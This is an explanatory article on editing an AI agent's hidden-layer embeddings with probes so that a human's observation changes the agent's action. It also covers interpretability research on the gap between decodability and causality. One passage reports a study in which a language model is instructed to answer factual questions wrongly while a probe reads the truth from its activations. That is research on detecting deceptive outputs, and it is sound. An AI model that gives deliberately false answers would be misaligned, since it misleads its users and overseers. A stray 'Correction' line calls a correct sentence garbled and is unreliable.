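# Editing an agent's internal representation with probes and human observations

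## What problem does editing an agent's embedding solve?

Embedding editing changes what a trained neural network does while it runs, without retraining it. A person supplies a fact, and a small program adjusts the numbers inside one of the network's layers until they match that fact. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) proposed using this technique for artificial agents that never trained with people and have no input through which people could inform them.

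Tucker and colleagues' motivating case is a self-driving car whose neural network converts sensor data, such as camera images, into throttle commands. Suppose the network fails to detect a nearby car that a person can see. The person can't tell the network about it, because the network doesn't take words as input. Engineers could build one that does, but they would have to decide on that before training it, and they would face the same problem with any other kind of information they hadn't planned for. The person could instead take over the controls, or somebody could correct the sensor data, and sometimes that is the better choice. Tucker and colleagues wanted something in between, where a person supplies the missing fact ("there is another car nearby") and the network still controls the throttle.

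### Policies, embeddings and probes

An agent's policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Here the policy is a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the new list on. Training sets the weights. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In one of the simulated cars that Tucker and colleagues trained, the policy receives the car's location and the occupancy of the eight grid cells around it, passes these through layers 128 numbers wide, and outputs one of two actions, go or stop.

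Now pick one hidden layer, number k, and cut the network just after it. The first part, M_k−, turns the observation x into a vector of activations z, and the second part, M_k+, turns z into the output y:

z = M_k−(x)

y = M_k+(z)

The vector z is the embedding. In a plain feed-forward network, where data pass through the layers once and in order, the second part receives only z. Two observations with the same embedding therefore lead to the same action, and replacing z can change the action without changing the weights or the observation.

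People cannot read z directly. None of its 128 numbers is labeled "car nearby", and no single number may hold that fact. A probe, p, is a small separate model that extracts such information by predicting a property s from the embedding. A property is a fact about the world that a person can state, such as whether a car is nearby or whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle.

To build a probe for the car, researchers freeze the trained policy and run it in many situations, recording each embedding z with the true answer s to "is there a car nearby?". They then train the probe, an ordinary classifier, to predict s from z. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a similar procedure for language models, where the labels annotate text. Training a probe takes little compute. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues,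 2022), training a probe for one layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, took about two minutes on a single graphics card.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·z + b, and compares it with a threshold, so its boundary in embedding space is flat. A non-linear probe has hidden layers and can bend the boundary. The difference matters when a policy stores a property in a combination of activations. Suppose that "car nearby" holds exactly when one of two activations is high and the other is low. No straight line separates those cases from the rest, so a linear probe will miss the property even though the embedding contains it. But a strong enough non-linear probe may compute the property from other information in the embedding. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) raised this concern about probes for sentence structure, because such a probe could act as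 a parser and output grammar that the language model does not represent.

The editing procedure comes from the same 2021 paper. Tucker, Qian and Levy took sentences with two grammatical readings, shifted a language model's embedding towards one reading or the other, and measured whether the model's output changed. They wanted to find out whether the model used its representation of grammar, and a change in output showed that it did. The 2022 proposal uses the same procedure to change an agent's behavior, so an edit succeeds only if the output changes. An edit that leaves the output unchanged can still inform an analyst, but in the car example it means a collision.

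### Human-assisted decision-making

Tucker and colleagues formalise the task as a problem they call "human-assisted decision-making", which builds on the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process describes one agent that observes the full state of its world. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward. In the partially observable version, the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state and may leave much of it out. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) extends this to several agents. Agent i receives its own observation o_i and picks its own action a_i, but the next state and the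 shared reward depend on all the agents' actions. In one of the paper's examples, two robots push a box together. Communication takes time that they could spend pushing, so between messages each robot has to act on its own sensor readings.

Solving such problems exactly is mostly infeasible. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents and a fixed number of steps, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. With an unlimited number of steps, finding an optimal solution is undecidable, according to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). In practice, trained policies are therefore likely to be approximations, and human-assisted decision-making uses them as they are.

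The set-up has a training phase and a test phase. (A capital S stands for the true state of the world here, and a small s for a property.) During training, N agents learn policies π_1 to π_N that maximise the shared reward

R(S, π_1(o_1), π_2(o_2), …, π_N(o_N))

and no person takes part. At test time a person joins, with an observation function O_h: S → o_h that gives what this person can see of the true state. The person need not see everything, but is only of use if o_h contains something relevant that o_i lacks. A hybrid policy then combines the person's observation, the agent's observation and the agent's policy into a new action:

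h(o_h, o_i, π_i) → a_i

The aim is to find an h that maximises

R(S, h_1(o_h, o_1, π_1), π_2(o_2), …, π_N(o_N))

In this expression, only the first agent gets help, while its teammates still act on their own observations using their original policies. This restriction is only in the notation, since the researchers edited two agents at once in one experiment. The reward is the same as in training. The person gives the agent information but no new goal, so the problem is much narrower than changing what an agent pursues.

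The third argument of h matters most for what follows. It is the policy itself and not merely the action that the policy would have chosen. A rule with access to the action alone could accept it or replace it, whereas a rule with access to the policy can open it at layer k. The definition is loose enough to admit very different rules, all the same. An h that ignores the person and returns π_i(o_i) qualifies, and so does one that ignores the policy and lets the person dictate the action. Tucker and colleagues ask only for a "good" one, and embedding editing is their candidate:

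h(o_h, o_i, π_i) = M_k+(z')

First, M_k− computes z from the agent's own observation o_i. Based on o_h, the person states a target value s' for the property. Small repeated shifts to z then produce the edited embedding z', for which the probe's output p(z') is s'.

One reason not to let the person choose the agent's action is that the person may not know which action is right. In another of the paper's simulations, an agent must cross a grid with obstacles to reach a second agent. A person who sees an obstacle can report it without knowing where the second agent is, but couldn't then say whether the first agent should pass above or below the obstacle. A good action depends on both the goal, which the agent's policy has, and the obstacle, which the person has seen.

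(Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted.)

The formal statement omits some practical constraints. O_h is a fixed function of the true state, while an agent's observation in a DEC-POMDP is a random draw, so the definition does not fit well when a person guesses or misjudges from one moment to the next. The person's observation must also be reduced to a target value for a property that already has a probe, even if the person can see a whole street. Researchers must choose that property and collect labels for it beforehand. The network therefore gains a few extra inputs but no general ability to take instructions. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, also requires labels: it lets users set concept values inside pretrained networks, but needs a small validation set with concept labels.

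### What the policy must already represent

The approach depends on the assumption that the network "already models some concept in its representation space", which Tucker and colleagues present as their key insight. An edit changes the value of a property the policy already represents rather than teaching it a new one.

In the car example, if training rewarded the policy for stopping when another car was near, its hidden layers probably came to differ between situations with and without a nearby car, and its later layers came to respond to that difference. When a sensor fails, the policy still has this learned distinction and response, but the embedding holds the wrong value, which an edit can correct. If the policy never encountered ice in training, however, it would not have learned embeddings that distinguish icy roads from dry ones, so a probe could not detect ice from them. Even if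 somebody pushed z in an arbitrary direction and named that direction "ice", the later layers would not have learned to respond by braking gently.

The assumption has two parts, that the embedding contains the property and that the later layers use it. A probe's accuracy on new examples is evidence only for the first. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues note that, in language models, probes show what information an embedding contains but not whether or how the model uses it.

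Later work gives some support for the assumption in trained agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* cites Mini and colleagues (2023), who found that intervening on an internal representation could alter a maze-solving agent's behaviour. The feature they intervened on was only imperfectly correlated with the true goal of the maze, so the concept inside a policy may not be the one the person has in mind.

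Editing therefore works much better as a remedy for a failed sensor than for a kind of fact the agent has never dealt with. A policy is most likely to represent a property that it needed during training, and it could only learn to use that property if its observations normally revealed it.

### How the roles of person and agent change

In ordinary supervisory control, an automated system acts while a person watches its output and decides when to step in. Tucker and colleagues liken the hybrid policy to this, but with the roles of human and agent reversed. They do not explain the reversal, but the formula makes it fairly clear. O_h takes the state of the world as input, not the agent's action, so the person watches the road rather than the car's decisions. The agent takes the last step, when the remaining layers of the policy turn the edited embedding into an action.

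Editing can also remove the need to decide when to step in. In the intersection simulation, the researchers applied the edit at every timestep, whether or not the car was about to do something dangerous. But a person who speaks up only when the car seems to have missed something still has to do some of the monitoring.

With this arrangement, the person doesn't have to know the right action or catch a wrong one in time. But a correct report doesn't guarantee a correct action. If the later layers respond badly to the edited embedding, the car keeps driving, and the hybrid policy gives the person no way to correct it. An engineer could still add an ordinary override.

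### Publication status

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* appeared as a preprint on 26 January 2022, with a promise to release the complete code "upon acceptance". dblp's bibliography page *Mycal Tucker*, last updated on 25 April 2024, lists the work only as a preprint. The related BERT study by Tucker, Eisape and colleagues appeared at the July 2022 meeting of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

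Tucker's MIT doctoral thesis, *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks*, followed in May 2024. Its abstract describes two lines of work, one on how artificial agents develop naming systems and one on whether language models use representations of syntax. The second uses edited embeddings for analysis, and the abstract does not mention human-assisted decision-making. Peer-reviewed work has applied the editing method to language models, but in Tucker's own work, the evidence for using it to steer agents comes from the preprint.

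## How does a human's observation become a changed action?

Engineers prepare the probe once, before anyone uses the agent. They freeze the policy, record pairs (z, s) at layer k, train the probe p on them and freeze that too. The edit itself runs each time a person reports something:

1. Pass the agent's observation through the first k layers to get z.
2. Start with z' = z and shift z' in small steps until the probe's output p(z') matches the target value s' that the person gave.
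3. Pass z' through the remaining layers and carry out the action that comes out.

Step 2 holds the weights of both the policy and the probe fixed and adjusts the embedding until the loss, a measure of error, is small. Standard training software can do this because ordinary neural-network training also reduces a loss, except that it adjusts the weights and holds the data fixed.

### Preparing the probe

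The policy has to stay frozen because the probe only works on embeddings from the network it was trained on. If the engineers retrain the policy, layer k may encode the property differently, and they will need a new probe.

In a simulation, the labels are available automatically because the simulator tracks every car's position. Outside a simulation, somebody has to produce them. For chest X-rays, Laguna and colleagues used labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports, and they discarded images with uncertain labels.

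It probably matters that the probe's training pairs come from situations in which the agent's sensors worked. If a camera misses a car completely, the embedding holds no trace of that car, so labeling the embedding "car nearby" only adds noise to the training data. The driving experiment in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* corrupted a car's observations only at test time.

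Someone also has to choose the layer, k. Tucker and colleagues used the third layer of an image classifier and the second layer of the simulated cars' networks. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) compares layers by how accurately a classifier predicts the property from each one on additional test data.

### Shifting the embedding

At run time, the loss L compares the probe's output p(z') with the person's target value s'. Its gradient, ∇L, is a vector that gives, for each activation in z', how fast the loss rises as that activation increases. Moving z' a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

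z' ← z' − δ∇L(p(z'), s')

Here δ is the step size. Tucker and colleagues print this update with a plus sign, which would raise the loss and push the probe's prediction away from what the person reported. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since they stop when the loss is low enough and the optimizer they name subtracts the gradient by default. *What if This Modified That?* also describes the same method as gradient descent, and Laguna and colleagues use a minus sign in their pseudocode for a similar edit.

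The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, though nothing is stochastic here because there is only one embedding to adjust. Momentum adds nine-tenths of the previous step to each new one, so the steps can grow to as much as ten times their original size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

The edit stops after a fixed number of steps or once the loss is below 0.001. If L is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no property, a loss of 0.001 means that the probe gives the target value a probability of 99.9%, far more than it needs to change its prediction. An edit that stops after a fixed number of steps may end while the probe still predicts the old value. In the intersection simulation, the researchers ran 50 steps per edit.

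### A worked example with a linear probe

If the probe is linear, a formula gives the edit directly. The probe computes a logit, ℓ = w·z + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. A positive logit means "car nearby" and a negative one means "no car nearby". The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 3 means a probability of about 95% that a car is nearby.

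Suppose we want to move the logit from ℓ to a target ℓ' by adding a vector Δ to z. Then w·Δ must equal ℓ' − ℓ. Any Δ is the sum of a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the logit and only makes the edit larger, so the smallest edit leaves it out. That means Δ = c·w for some number c, and substituting this into the requirement gives c‖w‖² = ℓ' − ℓ, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The smallest edit is therefore

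Δ = (ℓ' − ℓ)·w/‖w‖²

For example, if an embedding has only two activations, z = (1, −2), and a probe has w = (1, 2) and no bias, the logit is 1 − 4 = −3. The probe therefore assigns a probability of about 5% to a car being nearby. A person reports that there is one, and we set the target logit to +3. The logit has to rise by 6 and ‖w‖² is 5, so Δ = (6/5)·(1, 2) = (1.2, 2.4) and z' = (2.2, 0.4). The new logit is 2.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.

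In this example, the rest of the policy computes an action score v·z with v = (−1, −1), where a positive score means "go". The edit changes the score from 1 to −2.6, so the car stops.

Gradient descent gets there more slowly. With "car nearby" as the target, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−ℓ), and its gradient with respect to z is −(1 − σ(ℓ))·w. At ℓ = −3, the factor 1 − σ(ℓ) is about 0.953. One step with δ = 0.1 therefore adds 0.0953·(1, 2) to z:

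| | Embedding | Probe's logit | Action score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 | go |
| After one gradient step | (1.095, −1.809) | −2.52 | 0.71 | go |
| After the smallest edit to +3 | (2.2, 0.4) | 3 | −2.6 | stop |

With the misprinted plus sign, the first step would take the logit to −3.48 instead.

Each gradient here is a multiple of w, so gradient descent follows the same straight line as the formula. Without momentum, it takes eight steps to bring the logit above zero and about 50 to reach +3. The steps shrink as the probe's output approaches the target. Getting the loss below 0.001 would take about 2,000 steps, or roughly 200 with momentum of 0.9.

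The action changes on the fourth step, when the logit is still −1.2 and the probe still predicts that no car is nearby. It changes at this step only because of the numbers chosen for v. The boundary between "go" and "stop" differs from the probe's boundary, so in another policy the action might change much later or never.

### Choosing the target for a linear probe

The size of the embedding edit needed to reach a target logit of +3 depends on the scale of the probe's weights. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves the probe's yes-or-no answers unchanged but gives them far more confidence. The logit of z becomes −30, the smallest edit that reaches +3 shrinks to (0.66, 1.32), and the action score only falls to −0.98.

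Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that with few labeled examples and many activations, a linear boundary can often separate the two classes almost perfectly. When the separation is perfect, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights without limit. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared weights and tune its strength on held-out data. The penalty affects how far an edit moves the embedding, although nobody sees it at run time.

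Another problem arises when the policy has already detected the car. If the logit is 5 and the target is 3, the formula moves the embedding in the wrong direction and lowers the probe's predicted probability that the car is there. Gao and colleagues avoid this in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* by setting a minimum probability as the target. Their method converts that probability to a logit and applies the formula only if the current logit is lower. The size of the edit therefore depends on the input. When the aim is to make a language model's response less toxic, for example, a more toxic prompt gets a larger edit, whereas earlier methods added the same preset amount for every prompt.

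When a property has a numerical value, the target can be a range. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses target ranges for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. If the probe's reading is outside the range, the edit moves it to the nearest end. If it is inside, there is no edit. These policies are transformers, which hold a separate vector for each piece of the input, and the probe reads the average of those vectors. The edit adds the same shift to every vector, which the paper proves is the smallest total change that moves the average by the required amount.

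A probe can also predict several properties at once, with one column of weights for each. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives the edit in that case as

Δ = (Wᵀ)⁺δf

where W holds the columns of weights, δf lists the desired change in each reading, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse that picks out the smallest suitable Δ. With a single column it reduces to the formula above. It also allows an edit to hold some readings still, by setting their desired change to zero. Suppose that the first activation in the worked example is itself the reading for another property, and we want it to stay at 1. The edit becomes (0, 3), which still brings the logit to +3 but is slightly longer, at 3 units instead of 2.68.

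### What changes with a non-linear probe

With a linear probe, every report of "car nearby" moves the embedding in the same direction. A non-linear probe's gradient changes direction between embeddings, so the edit depends on the starting embedding and can follow a curved path.

In the earlier example, where "car nearby" depends on one of two activations being high and the other low, a probe with logit −z₁z₂ works if high means positive and low means negative. Suppose both activations are high, at z = (2, 1), so the logit is −2. The logit rises fastest in the direction (−1, −2), so the edit mainly lowers the second activation. This direction changes as z₂ falls, and with small steps the edit follows the hyperbola z₁² − z₂² = 3 through about (1.73, 0) to (2, −1), where the logit is +2. If the person reports the same fact when the activations start at (1, 2), the edit instead lowers the first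 activation and ends at (−1, 2).

When gradient descent follows a curved path, it doesn't generally end at the nearest suitable embedding. Here the nearest point to (2, 1) with a logit of +2 is about (2.55, −0.78), which is 1.87 units away, while gradient descent ends 2 units away.

An edit can also get stuck. From (1, 1), both activations shrink together towards (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the probe's probability is exactly one half. A slight nudge to one side would free it. But a non-linear probe can have true local optima, where every small change raises the loss although a better embedding exists further away. The multi-layer probes in both of Tucker's papers use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Wherever all the units in a hidden layer output zero, the probe's prediction is flat, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Tucker, Qian and Levy say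 that the method changes the probe's output "assuming non-zero gradients".

The search used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each activation, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and stopped once the loss had failed to improve for 5,000 consecutive steps. This stopping rule suits this kind of search because it doesn't require choosing a loss threshold in advance. But the loss can stop improving because the search has succeeded or because it has reached a local optimum, so an agent that acts on the result should also check that the probe now predicts the target value.

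Editing is also slow. One edit took up to a minute on a desktop graphics card, or under a second on average in batches of 80. That speed is acceptable for analyzing sentences but far too slow for driving, and a single car has no batch of embeddings to edit together. However, edits could be faster, because stopping after as few as 50 steps without improvement gave similar results.

### Adding a penalty for distance

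The update rule contains nothing that keeps z' near z. The edited embedding stays close only because the search begins at z and stops fairly soon. Laguna and colleagues build closeness into the objective. They start from the problem of finding the embedding nearest to z for which the probe, which they call q, predicts the target values c'. They then relax this to minimizing

λL(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')

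where d is the distance between the two embeddings, normally the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The number λ sets how much agreement with the person counts against closeness to the original embedding. A large λ makes the probe's output match the target more closely, and a small λ makes the edit smaller.

Because of this compromise, the probe's output may still contradict the person's observation after the edit. In the worked example with a linear probe, λ = 0.4 produces no edit, because any move away from z adds more distance than it saves in loss. With λ = 0.8, the best z' has a logit of −0.24, so the probe still gives "no car nearby" a slightly higher probability, although the action score has already dropped to −0.66. With λ = 3.2, the logit reaches 1.82. These values depend on the size of w, so the same λ could produce a much stronger or weaker edit in another network.

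Laguna and colleagues used λ = 0.8 in most of their experiments, as an untuned average case. When they varied λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on synthetic data and animal photographs, edits with higher values improved the network's predictions more. However, the target values in these tests were always correct, which favors a high λ.

A plot of embeddings from the synthetic data, along the two directions in which they varied most, shows the drawback of a larger λ. The edited embeddings mostly stayed near the originals at λ = 0.2, but at λ = 0.4 many already lay outside the region the originals occupied. The later layers were not trained on embeddings outside that region, so their response to them is harder to predict.

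The search itself is again gradient descent, this time with Adam, and it stops when z' has almost ceased to change or after a maximum number of steps. The target c' covers all the properties that the probe predicts. If the user corrects only some of them, the rest of c' keeps the probe's own original predictions, so the loss also penalizes an edit that disturbs those readings. (The same paper trains networks to respond better to such edits, which is a separate procedure.)

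### Policies with memory

A feed-forward policy computes a new embedding from each new observation, so an edit affects only one action. If the sensor is still failing at the next timestep, the edit has to be made again. A recurrent policy carries some of its activations forward, so an edit to those can also affect later actions.

The agents in the grid simulation, where one agent has to find another, are of this kind. Each contains a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which passes two vectors from one timestep to the next. The cell state c_t is its longer-term store, and the hidden state h_t is what the output layers receive. The two are linked by

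h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where o_t is a vector of gate values between 0 and 1, tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Editing only h_t can change the current action, but the cell state still holds the wrong value and can bring the error back at the next step. Editing only c_t after the network has computed h_t can change later actions but not the current one. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for the hidden state and the cell state, which have 128 numbers each, and edited both. They tried this for the first timestep alone and for longer runs of timesteps. But two separate edits don't necessarily preserve the equation above, so the LSTM may end up with a combination of states that it would never produce itself.

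Whether a lasting edit helps depends on whether the edited property changes. The agent that has to be found never moves, and it observes its own location only at the first timestep. After that it relies on memory, so a corrected location can stay correct for the whole episode. The obstacles around the other agent change whenever it moves. If "obstacle above" persists in that agent's memory after it has moved on, the edit is now false, and the person needs to send a new report.

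In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) found evidence that such edits persist in an LSTM language model. They studied sentences in which other words separate the subject from its verb, so the model has to retain whether the subject is singular or plural. They paused the model just after the subject, used probes to shift its hidden and cell states slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and let it continue processing the sentence. Probes at later words also became more accurate, in some cases by a growing margin. The gates changed too, although the researchers had not edited them directly.

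The share of sentences in which the model gave the correct verb a higher score than the wrong one rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for sentences that were grammatical but nonsensical. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" scored clearly higher, mainly because the score of "suggest" fell.

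In the same study, the LSTM encoded grammatical number one way around the subject and another way over the following words, and a probe trained on embeddings from the subject did poorly later in the sentence. A recurrent policy's encoding may also change over time, so the (z, s) pairs used to train its probes should include pairs from the timesteps at which a person is likely to report something.

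### Where the method came from

All the parts of the procedure come from attempts to explain what trained networks do. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wanted to know, for example, how much stripes matter when an image classifier recognizes a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and other random pictures, and used the activations in one layer to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. It corresponds to w in the worked example, scaled to length 1.

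They then calculated how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations start to move along that vector. This derivative measures sensitivity to an infinitesimally small step, so it doesn't produce an edited embedding to act on. In the worked example, the sensitivity of the action score is v·w/‖w‖, or about −1.34 per unit of distance. Multiplying this by the length of the edit, 2.68, gives the exact drop in the score, 3.6, but only because the rest of the example policy is linear. In a real network the derivative is reliable only close to z, and finding the effect of a large edit requires running the edited embedding through the remaining layers.

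Giulianelli and colleagues took a single gradient step, with a step size of 0.5 chosen by trial. Tucker, Qian and Levy repeated the step until the loss stopped improving, which made it practical to use non-linear probes of two and three layers. The 2022 proposal for agents kept their algorithm but masked a random part of the embedding while training the probe (a dropout probe). More recent work on language models and robots, by Gao and colleagues and Buurmeijer and colleagues, returns to linear probes, for which the formula gives the edit without a search and with very little computation.

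## When does an edit that changes the probe also change the action?

An edit changes the action only if it moves the embedding in a direction that the later layers respond to. Changing the probe's output doesn't guarantee this, because the probe is trained to predict the property regardless of how the policy uses it. Even an accurate probe may therefore read something that the policy doesn't use.

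### The overlap between probe and policy

With a linear probe and a linear action score v·z, the effect of an edit follows from the formula for the smallest edit. Moving the probe's logit by Δℓ shifts the embedding by Δℓ·w/‖w‖². Multiplying that shift by v gives

change in action score = Δℓ·(v·w)/‖w‖²

The product v·w measures the overlap between the direction the probe reads and the direction that drives the action. Take the earlier example again, with z = (1, −2), w = (1, 2) and an edit that raises the logit from −3 to +3. The table applies that edit to three policies that differ only in v:

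| v | v·w | Score before | Score after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 1 | −2.6 | go, then stop |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | go, then go |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2.6 | stop, then go |

Editing with v = (2, −1) changes the probe's output from "no car nearby" to "car nearby", but the score stays at 4 and the agent's car keeps driving. With v = (1, 1), the edit that changes the probe's output to "car nearby" also makes the agent's car start driving when it was stationary.

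Even when the two directions overlap, the overlap may be too small for the edit to change the action. If the policy in the top row had started from a score of 10 instead of 1, the logit would have had to rise by nearly 17 to change the action. Substantial overlap is also unlikely by chance. Two random directions in a space of 128 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.09, so an edit along the first would need to be about eleven times as long as an edit along the second to move the embedding equally far in the second direction. In a real policy the later layers are non-linear, so v is the gradient of the action score at the current embedding, and the overlap can differ between situations.

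Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured something close to this overlap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer wrongly when judging whether factual statements were true, and a linear probe read the truth from one layer. The researchers split that layer's activations into 16,384 component directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few components at a time. They then ranked the components by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 components. Chance would give fewer than one, but 88 of the probe's top 100 were still not among the 100 components that most affected the answer.

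Removing components that were on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing components that only the probe weighted changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking, at 12% for components on both lists and 8.5% for those only the probe weighted, so the probe-only components did have some effect. Removing a component is also cruder than shifting an embedding to a target value.

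An edit can also change a model's output when probes recover little from the representation being edited. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but replacing the vectors no longer affected the prediction.

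A probe can also detect a different variable that correlates with the property. If a policy stops whenever a car is near, "car nearby" and "about to stop" coincide in almost all the training data. A probe trained on a late layer to detect nearby cars might detect "about to stop" instead, and editing the representation to raise the probe's output would then make the agent stop without making it represent a car nearby.

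Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated two such variables in language models that reason in writing before they answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, a probe trained to read the upcoming candidate was right 97% of the time, while one trained to read the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it. The order reversed with a different model, task and type of probe, so the confusion isn't universal, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it has occurred.

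### When the policy reads another copy

An edit can also fail when the policy does use the property. Suppose two activations, z₁ and z₂, are both 1 when another car is nearby and both −1 when none is. The policy uses only z₁, with v = (−1, 0). At z = (−1, −1), the score is 1 and the agent's car goes.

A probe can detect a car from only one of the copies. If it reads only z₂, with w = (0, 1), an edit that moves its logit from −1 to +1 gives z' = (−1, 1). The probe now predicts a car, but the policy reads z₁, which is still −1, so the agent keeps going. If the probe weights both activations equally, with w = (1, 1), moving its logit from −2 to +2 gives z' = (1, 1). The policy's score then falls to −1 and the agent stops.

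Both probes are perfectly accurate, so engineers can't use accuracy to determine which one they have. Because z₁ and z₂ are always equal, the training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit the data equally well.

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* proposed dropout probes to deal with this. During training, a dropout layer in front of the probe sets a random selection of activations to zero and changes the selection as training goes on. With a dropout rate of one half, the probe in the example sees both copies a quarter of the time, one copy half of the time and neither copy a quarter of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss now depends on how it divides its weight:

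| Probe weights | Loss with both copies | Loss with z₂ only | Loss with z₁ only | Loss with neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The probe that relies on z₂ can only guess when z₂ is missing, so its average loss can't fall below 0.35, however large its weights. A probe with equal weights can approach 0.17, so training pushes the weights towards equality. Many software packages also scale up the remaining activations, which changes the numbers but not the ranking. Engineers switch dropout off during the edit so that the gradient reaches every copy at once.

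Exact duplicates are an easy case, where a penalty on squared weights would also favor (1, 1) over (0, 2). In a trained network, copies may differ in size and noise, and an ordinary probe will rely mostly on the one that is easiest to read. Dropout sometimes removes that copy, and the probe can only do better then by giving the weaker copy more weight.

Earlier researchers dealt with the problem by training many linear classifiers on the same layer. A dropout probe needs only one classifier, but it requires choosing a dropout rate. It also spreads the edit over every activation that carries information about the property, including those the policy uses for something else, and it doesn't help when the policy doesn't use the property.

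### How much redundancy is there?

Tucker and colleagues estimated redundancy in the agent that crosses the obstacle grid. Their measure uses mutual information, I(S, Z), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. Its unit here is the nat, and learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth 0.69 nats. They split the agent's 128-number hidden state Z into halves Z₁ and Z₂, let S be the presence or absence of obstacles in the eight surrounding cells, and calculated

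R = I(S, Z₁) + I(S, Z₂) − I(S, Z)

Each half held about 0.7 nats of information on average across five trained teams, and the whole state held about 0.8, which gives R = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. Either half alone appears to hold most of the information in the whole state.

The formula measures redundancy minus synergy, where synergy is information available only from the two halves together. Adding the information in each half counts what they share twice. Subtracting the information in the whole removes one of those counts, but it also subtracts the synergy. If the halves are identical copies of an even-odds fact, R = 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69. If instead the fact holds exactly when one activation is high and the other low, with all four combinations equally likely, neither activation alone gives any information about the fact, and R = 0 + 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. If the three terms are exact, a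 positive R therefore means that redundancy is at least R.

However, Tucker and colleagues estimated each of the three terms by training a neural network to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information, and imperfect training makes the estimate too low. Underestimating I(S, Z) inflates R. If the whole state held 1.4 nats and the estimates for the halves were correct, there would be no net redundancy. Underestimating the halves lowers R, but the whole state has twice as many inputs and is probably harder to estimate.

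Such an error is possible. Each cell contains an obstacle with 10% probability, so eight independent cells inside the grid carry up to 2.6 nats, more than three times the estimate for the whole state. Alternatively, the agent may not keep track of every obstacle. The standard deviations are all below 0.1, but they measure differences between teams, so they wouldn't reveal a bias that all the estimates share.

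The result makes redundancy likely, but "proves", the word used in the paper's appendix, is too strong. The same method also gave positive values for the simulated cars and for the other memory states in the grid agents. But the method can't show whether the probe and the policy rely on different copies. Testing that requires comparing edits made with and without dropout.

### The experiments on BERT

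Tucker and colleagues made that comparison for their image classifier and agents. A later study made it for language models, which helped overturn an earlier negative result. The earlier result came from *What if This Modified That?*, which tested edits on two versions of BERT, one that fills in a missing word and one that answers questions about a sentence. Both were tested on ambiguous sentences. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both fall, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

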